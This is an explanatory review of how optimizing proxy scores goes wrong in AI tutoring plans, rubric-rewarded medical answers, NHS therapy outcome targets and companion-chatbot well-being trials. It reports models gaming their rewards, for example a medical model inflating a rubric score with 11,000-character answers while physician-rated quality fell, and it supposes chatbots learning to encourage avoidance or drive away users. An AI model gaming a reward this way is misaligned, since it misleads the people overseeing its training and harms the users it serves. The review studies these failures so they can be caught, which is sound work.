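### Training that kept some variety

The researchers also trained four versions of Qwen on plans that corrected only one decision in the original plan. On the training cases, these versions scored between 0.10 and 0.25, compared with 0.185 for the untrained model and 0.40 for the fully trained one. The best version achieved about 30% of the full gain. The researchers conclude that, in practice, a model can score high only by repeating the same choices.

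That conclusion doesn't follow. If the five decisions contributed equally, correcting one would produce about 20% of the gain, and the best version produced more than that. The small example above also shows that a plan with two kinds of content can keep 80% of the maximum. A fair test would correct all five decisions while keeping the activities varied, which no version in the experiment did.

### What the educators disliked

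When the educators named the weakest aspect of a plan, 19–25% of their comments on the trained model's plans mentioned repetition, compared with at most 3% for the original plans. Those who mentioned it gave an average rating of 2.2, and those who didn't gave 3.2. Even 3.2 is far below 4.46, so either many educators disliked the repetition without naming it as the weakest aspect, or something else had also become worse.

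The descriptions became less specific to the learner. The share of their words that also appeared in the learner's story fell from 21% to 3%. The researchers had taken the descriptions in the training examples from a bank of 100 stock phrases that fit any learner, and 748 of the 750 descriptions in the trained model's plans came word for word from that bank. An educator who reads five generic sentences per activity may mark a plan down regardless of the choices behind them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of the repetition. Pairing the same choices with descriptions written for each learner would separate the two.

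The two sets of plans also came from different models, and no educator rated the untrained Qwen. The researchers reply that the untrained Qwen matched Gemini on the index and on how often it repeated itself. Its descriptions also referred to the learner about as often as Gemini's. These similarities make a large difference in quality less likely, but the match on the index adds little evidence because the index did not predict the educators' ratings.

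No learner followed any of these plans, so educators' opinions are used here as a proxy for learning. A plan with five rounds of practice may look dull to an educator and still work. Training on a theory of teaching doesn't always lower ratings. In *TACT* (2026), learners who chatted with an English tutor trained to follow a taxonomy of teaching behaviors rated its teaching 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of the same model without the training. Those learners didn't take a test, so this result is also based on opinion.

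### Valid for measuring, valid for optimizing

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure may be unsafe to optimize, because training produces behavior that nobody checked when validating the measure.

The general claim is right, and other work supports it better than this experiment does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that separates the two kinds of validity. A proxy must correlate with the true goal under ordinary behavior, and reward hacking occurs when a model optimized for that proxy does worse on the true goal than ordinary behavior does. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed correlated with short commutes as long as cars drove normally. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left other drivers stuck.

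The adaptivity index has not met the first half of that definition, at least with educators' ratings as the goal. Before training, its correlation with the ratings was −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The educators also rated the 30 lowest-scoring plans about the same as the 8 highest-scoring ones, even though those 30 scored lower on the index than random choices do on average. The index may never have measured good teaching, in which case training on it did not break a working measure.

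The ratings can't settle this, however. Before training, 90% of them were a 4 or a 5, and the educators agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so the ratings could hardly correlate with anything. Agreement rose to 0.27 in the second round, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is low but not unusual for judgments of teaching. Raters in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), a large Google study, reached 0.36 on one tutor's replies.

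The researchers base their claim of validity partly on a checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 tests of language models. They believe the index would do well on it. But the checklist includes verifying the quality of automatically generated test items, and these stories mostly failed to convey one of the five facts the index relies on.

Ordinary validation would probably miss such problems. *Chasing the Tail* traces over-optimization to errors among the highest-scoring answers. An untrained model rarely produces these answers, so a validation study that samples ordinary answers will contain few of them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which reward models that ranked answers more accurately did not produce better language models.

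### The same weakness in medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which, unlike in the tutoring study, a model found the weakness through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer health questions. An LLM judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria it met. The held-out measure used separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

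After training, the model's score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case. Language models did all the scoring, and no patients or doctors took part. But two judges that saw no criteria also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

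The problem here was compensation rather than repetition, since a sum lets easy points offset important failures. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about going to the hospital, and it is much easier to produce. The held-out score ended at 34.9 when the researchers kept the criteria word for word but gave credit only for whole groups of them, and at 36.7 when the judge gave the whole list a single score. Both are well short of 54.1, so adding up separate criteria explains only part of the damage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same kind of reversal and attributed it to criteria that leave out important ways to fail, which may explain some of the rest.

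### Rules for scores used in training

The best-supported rule is to work out which behavior would earn a perfect score before training on that score. For the adaptivity index this takes only arithmetic, which would have shown that the top-scoring plan makes the same choice five times. When the maximum is too hard to calculate, a developer can edit existing answers and see how the score changes. The medical researchers did this with the untrained model's answers. Merely naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

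The tutoring experiment also supports reporting each part of a score separately, since the average rose while one decision got worse. It supports tracking qualities that the score leaves out, such as repetition. Developers should check that the test cases contain the facts the score relies on. They should also compare the score with expert judgment on a mix of good and deliberately bad outputs, because experts who see only decent plans may give nearly all of them a 4 or a 5.

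It is less clear how to build a score that is safe to train on. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend scoring the variety and progression of a whole sequence. They also suggest testing the tutor on pairs of cases that differ in one fact about the learner, to see whether its choices change. Both ideas are sensible but untested as rewards. A tutor could satisfy a variety score by shuffling its activities, and it could change its choices whenever the learner differs, even if the changes don't suit the learner.

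The researchers tried to repair the score by making it account for the learner's progress. They assumed that the learner advances a stage every two activities and has a sound basic understanding by the third, then rescored the existing plans. Repetition was now the best plan for only 45 of the 432 possible combinations of facts, but the trained model's plans still scored slightly higher than the originals, 0.34 to 0.27. With faster or slower assumed progress, the difference ranged from −0.02 to +0.15, so the new score never clearly favored the plans that the educators preferred. The researchers did not train a model on the new score, and they assumed the pace of progress rather than measuring it in learners.

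## Symptom scales as targets in talking therapy

Symptom questionnaires have been used as targets for much longer than the adaptivity index, a new score that one research team had tried to optimize. Since 2008, England's National Health Service has offered free talking therapy for depression and anxiety through a program now called NHS Talking Therapies, formerly Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT). Patients fill in the same short questionnaires at every session, and the government sets national targets for how many should get better. This puts pressure on therapists and managers to raise the scores, which can encourage many of the same shortcuts as training a model to raise them.

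The program received 1.81 million referrals in 2025-26, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). About 1.17 million of them led to at least one appointment, and 674,683 led to a completed course of treatment, which took 8.6 sessions on average.

### The questionnaires and the targets

The PHQ-9 measures depression. Patients rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms, such as low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating, in the past two weeks. Each rating runs from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a total from 0 to 21. For some conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and social anxiety, a more specific questionnaire replaces the GAD-7.

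Therapists used to collect scores only at the start and end of treatment, if at all. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England*, a 2015 commentary defending the program, says that earlier services had outcomes for fewer than 40% of patients. Those services probably overestimated their success, because patients with missing scores tend to have done worse. Collecting scores at every session mostly solves this problem, because the last available score can serve as the final one. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018), last updated in 2024, reports outcomes for 98.5% of treated patients, and the service counts the rest as not recovered.

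A patient counts as a clinical case with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more or a GAD-7 score of 8 or more. The manual defines three outcomes:

- Recovery means that the patient started at or above at least one cut-off and finished below both.
- Reliable improvement means that the PHQ-9 fell by at least 6 points or the GAD-7 by at least 4, and that neither rose by that much.
- Reliable recovery means that the patient meets both definitions.

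The current targets come from NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, and the latest results from NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance August 2026* (2026).

| | Target for 2026/27 | Target for 2028/29 | Result, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable recovery | 51% | 53% | 47.5% |
| Reliable improvement | 69% | 71% | 67.8% |

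The older target was a 50% recovery rate and did not require reliable improvement. The service first reached it in January 2017, and the recovery rate for 2025–26 was 50.1%.

### How large a change has to be

Jacobson and Truax proposed the usual test for reliable change in 1991. It divides a patient's change by the amount of change that measurement error alone would typically produce:

reliable change index = (last score − first score) / (√2 × SD × √(1 − reliability))

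Here SD × √(1 − reliability) is the typical error in one score, and the √2 accounts for error in both scores. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Only about 5% of patients whose condition had not changed would have an index that extreme.

Suppose the PHQ-9 has an SD of 5.5 and a reliability of 0.85. The typical error is then 2.1 points in one score and 3.0 points in the difference between two scores. A reliable change must exceed 1.96 × 3.0 = 5.9 points, which means at least 6 because scores are whole numbers. Different estimates of the SD and reliability give different thresholds. For example, the NHS requires 4 points on the GAD-7, while Richards and Borglin calculated a threshold of 5.

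Two invented patients show how far the definitions can disagree.

| | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 10 → 9 | 7 → 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | 22 → 12 | 14 → 9 | No | Yes | No |

Amir has barely changed, but he counts as recovered because his depression score crossed the cut-off. Ruth has gone from severe to moderate depression, and her life may be very different, but she still counts as a case. The anxiety scores matter too. If Amir's GAD-7 had ended at 8, he would not count as recovered. If it had fallen from 7 to 3, he would count as reliably recovered, although his depression score fell by only one point and his anxiety was never above the cut-off. Ruth would not count as reliably improved if her GAD-7 had risen by 4 points or more, however much her depression had lifted.

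Requiring reliable change also makes it harder for services to benefit from chance variation in scores. NHS England warns services against discharging patients as soon as they reach the recovery threshold. One reason is that these patients may not yet have learned how to stay well. Another is that a score can reach the threshold by chance. Suppose a patient's true PHQ-9 level stays at 11, with a typical error of 2.1 points. The chance of a score of 9 or less is about 24% in any one session and, if the errors are independent, about 89% at least once in eight sessions. A therapist who ends treatment as soon as such a score appears will usually record a recovery in a patient who has not changed, assuming the anxiety score is low enough. If the patient's initial score was also 11, a reliable fall would require a score of 5 or less, and the chance of seeing one in eight sessions is only about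 4%.

### Who is counted

The published recovery rates leave out most of the people referred, because a patient needs at least two sessions to be assessed for recovery, as Burke, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*. In 2022–23, just under half of the patients with at least two sessions recovered, which was about 28% of everyone who started treatment and 19% of everyone referred.

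Burke and colleagues also examined records from Norfolk and Waveney, an area of about a million people. Patients completed the scheduled treatment in only 26% of referrals, declined the treatment offered in 31%, and dropped out in 22%. PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reports that some therapists have objected to how the service handles such cases, saying that dropouts distort the figures.

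Neither 50% nor 19% is a fair summary of how well the therapy works. Some people need only an assessment and advice, and others need a different service, so not every referral that ends without a course of therapy is a failure. Dropping out doesn't always remove a patient from the figures, because anyone who leaves after the second session still has a last score.

A recovery rate that counts only the patients who stay is a risky target, though. Suppose a service treats 100 patients and 50 recover. If it then starts discouraging 20 unpromising patients after one session, four of whom would have recovered, its recovery rate rises from 50% to 57.5% (46 of 80), but four fewer people get well. NHS England tries to prevent this by also asking that at least 60% of the people assessed go on to a course of treatment. A chatbot company that reported symptom changes only among users still active after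 a month would have the same problem, and training on that figure could reward a model for driving away users who were not improving.

### Which patients a target favors

Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow (2023), in *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service Delivery*, applied different definitions of success to the same records of about 7,000 patients treated by one service between 2009 and 2012. Their test of reliable change was stricter than the NHS's because it required a reliable fall on both questionnaires.

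| Depression at the start (PHQ-9) | Recovered | Reliable change on both scales |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (5–9) | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe (20–27) | 22.9% | 40.6% |

A service can therefore raise its recovery rate by taking mild cases, and its rate of reliable change by avoiding them. Managers need not plan this. Wheeler and colleagues note that, through simple trial and improvement, referral habits and decisions about extending treatment could drift toward the patients most likely to succeed. Reinforcement learning works by a similar process of trial and improvement.

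From April 2018, NHS guidance required part of each service's payment to depend on outcomes. A service received an outcome payment for a patient only if the improvement was reliable. It got the full amount if the patient also recovered, and otherwise a share that depended on how far the patient had moved toward recovery. Under such a rule, a service receives some payment for Ruth and none for Amir, which is clearly better than relying on the recovery rate alone. But the records that Wheeler and colleagues analyzed predate the scheme, so their study shows which patients services would have benefited from choosing, not that any service chose them.

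The current headline target, reliable recovery, is stricter than either of its parts, but it is still easier for some patients to meet than others. On the PHQ-9 alone, a score that starts between 10 and 15 needs to fall by 6 points, while one that starts at 20 needs to fall by 11 and one that starts at 27 by 18. Age and area also predict success. In Norfolk and Waveney, 71% of patients over 70 recovered, compared with 43% of those aged 16 and 17, and people in poorer areas did worse than people in richer ones.

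Some evidence suggests that services weren't widely selecting easy cases. In 2022–23, patients whose main problem was depression started with an average PHQ-9 score of 17.2, and NHS England found little variation between areas. If many services had been turning away severe cases, the average would probably have been lower and varied more between areas. However, average severity doesn't show whether services selected patients by age, income or likelihood of finishing treatment.

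### Pressure on staff

The most direct evidence of manipulation comes from therapists. Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, surveyed 650 of the program's workers in 2019, and 41% said they had been asked to manipulate data. The British Sociological Association (2021) published some of their accounts. One therapist was told to complete forms on behalf of clients. Another was told not to upload a questionnaire that showed a specific anxiety disorder, so that the patient would count as recovered on the standard questionnaires. Some managers encouraged staff to repeat questionnaires until the answers were positive.

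*Slaves to the machine*, published by BACP, the professional association for counselors, describes an anonymous counselor who had worked mainly with refugees and asylum seekers for ten years. The counselor's service ended this work because these clients' recovery rates were lowering its overall figures and managers feared losing the contract.

These accounts are specific and plausible, but they don't show how common the practices are. Staff with grievances may be more likely to answer a survey, being asked to change data is different from changing it, and the 41% covers attendance records as well as symptom scores. The NHS manual's list of practices to avoid includes shifting to milder patients and offering a single workshop after the assessment so that it technically counts as a course. The list suggests that officials took the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that services were doing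 these things.

The official reply to Cotton was weak because it did not address symptom scores. *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (Dalton, 2021) reports that the NHS's mental health director said patients give their views on the service outside sessions, without the therapist present. That applies to satisfaction surveys, which very few patients complete, according to OpenSAFELY, a platform for analyzing health records. The manual's advice that patients enter their symptom scores online before each session is a better safeguard, because it makes it harder for a therapist to influence the answers.

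There is also evidence that results improved because patients received more treatment. Saunders, Cape and colleagues (2020), in *Improvement in IAPT outcomes over time*, studied nearly 88,000 patients at seven London services from 2012 to 2019. As recovery rates rose, patients received more sessions, closer together, and missed fewer appointments. Patients with more sessions and fewer missed appointments were also more likely to recover, even after adjusting for initial severity. But the study was observational, and patients who are getting better may be more willing to keep coming.

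In the same services, the share of patients with no record of the problem being treated also fell from around 45% to under 10%. Recording the problem helps a therapist choose the right treatment, but it also determines which anxiety questionnaire counts toward recovery. Part of any change in the recovery rate could therefore come from a change in how recovery was measured.

Pressure to manipulate scores is well documented, but its effect on the national figures is unknown. The effect is unlikely to be enormous, because the recovery rate has stayed close to 50% since 2017 and reliable recovery is still below its target. Both rates would presumably be higher if services could easily inflate them.

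### Improvement without treatment

Even honestly reported scores don't show how much of a patient's improvement the therapy caused. People tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad, and an unusually bad week is usually followed by a more ordinary one, so their next scores will on average be better with or without treatment (regression to the mean). Many episodes of depression also end on their own after some months (natural recovery). The reliable change index corrects for neither, since it tests only whether a change is larger than measurement error.

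*Improving access to psychological therapies (IAPT) in the United Kingdom*, a meta-analysis of ten years of the program's results, acknowledges both problems. The studies it combined had no untreated comparison groups, and only four followed patients after treatment, for between 4 and 52 weeks. Defenders of the program can reply that its treatments have already beaten control groups in randomized trials, and that its results are broadly in line with those trials. This is a good argument for the therapy, but it would not help a developer who wanted to train a new chatbot on the scores, because nobody has yet shown that the chatbot works.

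Another difficulty is response shift, in which a patient's standard for judging symptoms changes during treatment, so the same answer no longer means the same thing. A man who has been depressed for years may at first report poor concentration on "several days" because he has forgotten what good concentration is like. After therapy he notices every lapse and reports it on "more than half the days," so his score gets worse although he has improved. A score can also improve when the patient has not, because he has come to regard exhaustion as normal and stopped reporting it. The PHQ-9 asks how often symptoms occur rather than how bad they are, which probably reduces the problem. As with Nadia's changed standard for speaking up at work, a control group would not remove the problem, because the treatment itself causes the shift.

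Outcomes outside the questionnaires can help show whether improvement lasts and extends to daily life. Burke and colleagues followed patients from 2019–20 and found that 39% of those who had recovered were later referred again, to the same program or to more specialized care, compared with 53% of those who had not. Recovery is therefore associated with fewer later referrals, though it is less lasting than the word suggests. Some new referrals are to be expected, because depression often returns even after successful treatment. Employment is another useful check. The British Safety Council's *More people with mental health issues are seeking employment advice* cites an Office for National Statistics analysis that linked the therapies to better pay and a higher chance of having a job.

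### The Therabot trial

A randomized trial of a therapy chatbot shows how much symptoms can improve without treatment. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (NEJM AI, 2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues at Dartmouth recruited 210 American adults who had significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot, a chatbot the team had built, for four weeks. The other 104 went on a waiting list and got access after the eight-week study ended.

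The table shows the average change in depression scores among participants with symptoms of depression.

| | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | −6.13 | −7.93 |
| Waiting list | −2.63 | −4.22 |
| Difference | −3.50 | −3.71 |

Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also fell significantly more in the Therabot group. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average.

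The waiting-list group, which had no chatbot, improved by more than half as much as the Therabot group. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly 40% of the waiting-list group would have met the NHS's 6-point threshold on the PHQ-9 after eight weeks, compared with about 65% of the Therabot group. A developer who looked only at users' scores before and after would have credited the chatbot with 7.9 points of improvement, but the difference between the groups was 3.7 points.

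That is still a substantial benefit. The researchers estimated the effect on depression at 0.85 to 0.90 SD, using a statistical model of the odds of improvement. Dividing the difference by the spread of the changes gives about 0.6 SD.

The waiting-list comparison rules out regression to the mean and natural recovery as explanations, but not the effects of expecting to get better, receiving attention, or spending six hours putting one's troubles into words. People on a waiting list also know they aren't being treated yet, and some may put off seeking other help until their turn comes. Comparing Therabot with an equally engaging chatbot that gave no therapy would separate most of these effects from those of the therapy itself. Comparing it with a human therapist would instead test whether it could replace one.

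Participants also rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot, meaning the bond they felt with it and how far they agreed with it on the goals and tasks of therapy. Their ratings were similar to those that patients give human therapists, but the ratings of human therapists came from other studies with different patients, so the comparison was not randomized. Alliance ratings would also be a risky reward, for the same reasons as other user ratings.

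### Training on clients' outcomes

Heinz and colleagues fine-tuned Therabot on conversations written by experts and used the symptom scores only to evaluate it, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a chatbot is trained to improve those scores.

In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues came closer to rewarding an outcome. They had a language model play a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden goal for the conversation. After each reply, the simulated user updated a score for its emotional state, and the final score was the reward. Training a small Qwen model this way raised its score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100.

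The benchmark relies on the same kind of simulated user, so it is not much of a held-out measure. The reward also doesn't measure anything after the conversation ends. A person can feel much better at the end of a chat and be just as depressed two weeks later, particularly if the chat helped them avoid something they needed to face. This experiment, like the earlier ones by Baldo and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, did not measure the symptoms of real clients.

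Records like the NHS's could in principle supply real outcomes in large numbers. NHS England recorded 58,029 completed courses of therapy in June 2026, and most patients provide a symptom score at every session. A shortage of data would be less of an obstacle here than in most forms of user growth.

However, each score is very weak evidence about any one session. With the figures used earlier, measurement error alone makes the difference between two PHQ-9 scores vary by about 3 points, while a patient who improves by 6 points over eight sessions improves by less than a point per session on average. The questionnaire also covers the past two weeks, so answers given a week apart partly describe the same days. A developer would have to average over very many patients to learn whether one way of replying was better than another.

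Randomly assigning patients to different versions of the chatbot would control for regression to the mean and natural recovery. The developer should also reward the size of the improvement rather than recovery, because a reward for crossing the cut-off would give no credit for Ruth's 10-point fall. The score should include everyone who was assigned, so that driving patients away does not raise it.

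None of this would stop a chatbot from lowering the score without helping the patient. The NHS manual warns that when a patient with PTSD reports fewer intrusive memories, the patient may be recovering or may only have become better at avoiding reminders of the trauma. It tells therapists to check the questions about avoidance before concluding that the patient has improved. A chatbot rewarded for reducing intrusive memories might learn to encourage avoidance, which reduces them quickly but keeps the disorder going. Including the avoidance questions in the reward would help with this shortcut, but the chatbot could learn others, such as persuading patients that their symptoms are normal and not worth reporting.

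Developers would therefore need held-out measures that a chatbot cannot easily improve just by getting users to report milder symptoms. The NHS already collects some candidates, including whether patients return to work or need treatment again. It also asks how far their problems interfere with work, home life and relationships, but this is another self-report. Like delayed tests of learning, these outcomes are better suited to checking a finished chatbot than to training one.

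## Well-being over weeks of chatbot use

Most people who tell a chatbot about their lives are not patients, so no health service records how they feel from week to week. Researchers have to recruit users, assign them to different chatbots and question them again later. Several teams have done this, with groups ranging from a few hundred people to more than 12,000. None of them trained a model on well-being, but their trials show how much users' well-being differs between chatbots that behave differently, and a training process would have to detect that difference.

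### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

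The researchers found no significant effect of either the voice or the type of conversation on any of the four outcomes, but they could have missed modest effects. About 327 people used each form of the chatbot, and a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of around 0.22 SD or more, unless the analysis also uses people's starting scores. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT is better or worse than none.

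People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Nobody randomized the amount of use, so this may mean that heavy use harms people, that lonely people talk to chatbots more, or both. A developer who assumed that heavy use was the cause might reward short conversations in training, which could teach the model to be curt.

An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did report small differences between the conditions, in analyses that adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. Adjusting for something the treatment can change is risky. Suppose the engaging voice keeps everyone talking ten minutes a day longer than text would. If two people both talk for 15 minutes a day, one by voice and one by text, the voice user would have talked for only five minutes by text. The two probably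 differed from the start, so comparing them gives up the benefit of randomization.

### Liking, wanting and benefit

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's personality much more drastically. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it runs to shift its behavior. Adding their vector to Llama-3.1-70B made the model seek a relationship with the user. It joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made the model formal and distant. The researchers used five strengths, from −1 to +1.

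They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions and paid them to talk to the chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 90% of participants reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the versions.

Before and after the month, participants answered short standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social ties. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The table shows how the relationship-seeking versions differed from the distant ones. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100.

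| | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

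Kirk and colleagues interpret these results with a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. People's liking for the relationship-seeking versions faded as the novelty wore off, while they slowly grew to like the distant ones more. They still wanted the relationship-seeking versions more. Sadness at the end of the week grew with every version, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending.

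The researchers also classified each participant by whether liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern they describe as a sign of dependency. About a quarter of people would show this pattern if both trends were random noise around zero, so the figure means little by itself. The randomized comparison is more informative. Relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, although the evidence is modest (one-sided P = 0.025).

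A developer would choose different versions depending on which of these measures became the target. The relationship-seeking versions do much better in ratings from the first session, which resemble the data used in preference training, but their advantage is much smaller by the twentieth session. They might also do better on a measure of wanting, such as how often people come back, even as people enjoy them less. Emotional health after a month gives no reason to prefer either kind.

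Engagement and attachment were both highest at a moderate steering strength of +0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model behaved like the steered model at about +0.3. Training on short-term ratings would produce such a trend, though companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

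The result for emotional health is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. But it only compares chatbots with each other, so the difference would still be zero if every version had helped or harmed people equally. The researchers also recruited 1,506 people who had a single session and answered the questionnaires again after a month without the chatbot. People who discussed personal matters for four weeks ended up about as well as this group, and people who discussed policy ended up slightly better. This comparison deserves little weight, because participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies and the interval printed for the policy group doesn't fit its estimate.

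In the randomized trial, people who discussed personal matters finished with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed policy. If a developer trained a chatbot to improve this outcome, the easiest way for it to do so might be to change the subject whenever a user brought up a problem.

### Advice that people follow

A second trial from the UK AI Security Institute shows the same temptation after a single conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomized groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. The chatbots in the first eight groups differed in how much their instructions stressed safety and concrete actions, and in whether they had personal information about the user. About 95%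 of participants came back two to three weeks later, with no sign that dropout differed between groups.

By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% had followed it.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms and satisfaction into a single well-being score, in units close to one SD. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up two weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). Training on mood at the end of the conversation would therefore teach a model to talk about hobbies rather than problems, with no detectable benefit at the follow-up.

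In the steering experiment, the version that most improved people's mood in the moment brought no later benefit. Here, the conversations that left people feeling worse did no detectable later harm. Immediate mood was a poor guide to later well-being in both cases, but it overestimated benefit in the first and harm in the second, so a developer couldn't correct for this just by subtracting a constant from scores for pleasant conversations.

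Whether people follow the advice looks like a better proxy, since it concerns what they do after the chat. At the follow-up, people who followed advice on a problem had improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't. But the gap was larger in the hobby group, at 0.17. People who follow advice may have been more likely to improve anyway, or more inclined to report improvement. A model rewarded when people follow its advice could also raise its score by recommending only easy things.

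One variation, in which the chatbot had personal information about the user, did seem to help. Well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than when the chatbot lacked this information (interval 0.01 to 0.08), which only brought these users level with the hobby group. This was one of many comparisons in the study, so another trial would need to confirm it.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals who got worse. In each group, about 6–8% of people moved into the clinical range on a short depression or anxiety questionnaire, or worsened by a reliable amount. The rates were similar whether people had discussed problems or hobbies. At these rates, a company with a hundred million users would see millions of such cases in a few weeks, and without a comparison group it could not tell how many its chatbot had caused.

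### Five days of personalization

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied personalization over a shorter period. Participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one that remembered the earlier conversations, or one with a summary of the person's answers to a long survey. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 9.75% dropped out, at similar rates in the three groups. The analysis covers 992 people who completed all five sessions.

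Personalization made little difference to most outcomes, including how close people felt to the chatbot. The measure closest to well-being was self-efficacy, people's confidence in their ability to handle things, and it didn't differ between the groups either. The researchers planned to recruit enough people to detect effects of 0.30 SD, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of the size Luettgau and colleagues found.

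Closeness rose from one session to the next in all three groups, as did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness. In the four-week steering experiment, participants' feeling that the chatbot understood them declined by 1.7 points a week. The studies used different models, topics and questions, so their results don't contradict each other. But a developer who stops measuring after five days may see only the period when people are warming to a chatbot.

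After the five days, participants who had used the chatbot without personal information or the one with memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. Those whose chatbot used the survey did not show the same decline with friends and experts. There was no group without a chatbot, so the decline could have another cause, such as answering the same questions twice. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, but the difference between groups was statistically significant only for experts. Ratings of the chatbot would not show this kind of effect.

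### Comparisons with people who had no assigned chatbot

The trials described so far randomly assigned people only to different chatbots. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial included 12,365 people and that the AI group rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

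Participants in the French trial therefore enjoyed the conversations but reported that their lives got slightly worse. A model trained on conversation ratings would have received a positive signal throughout.

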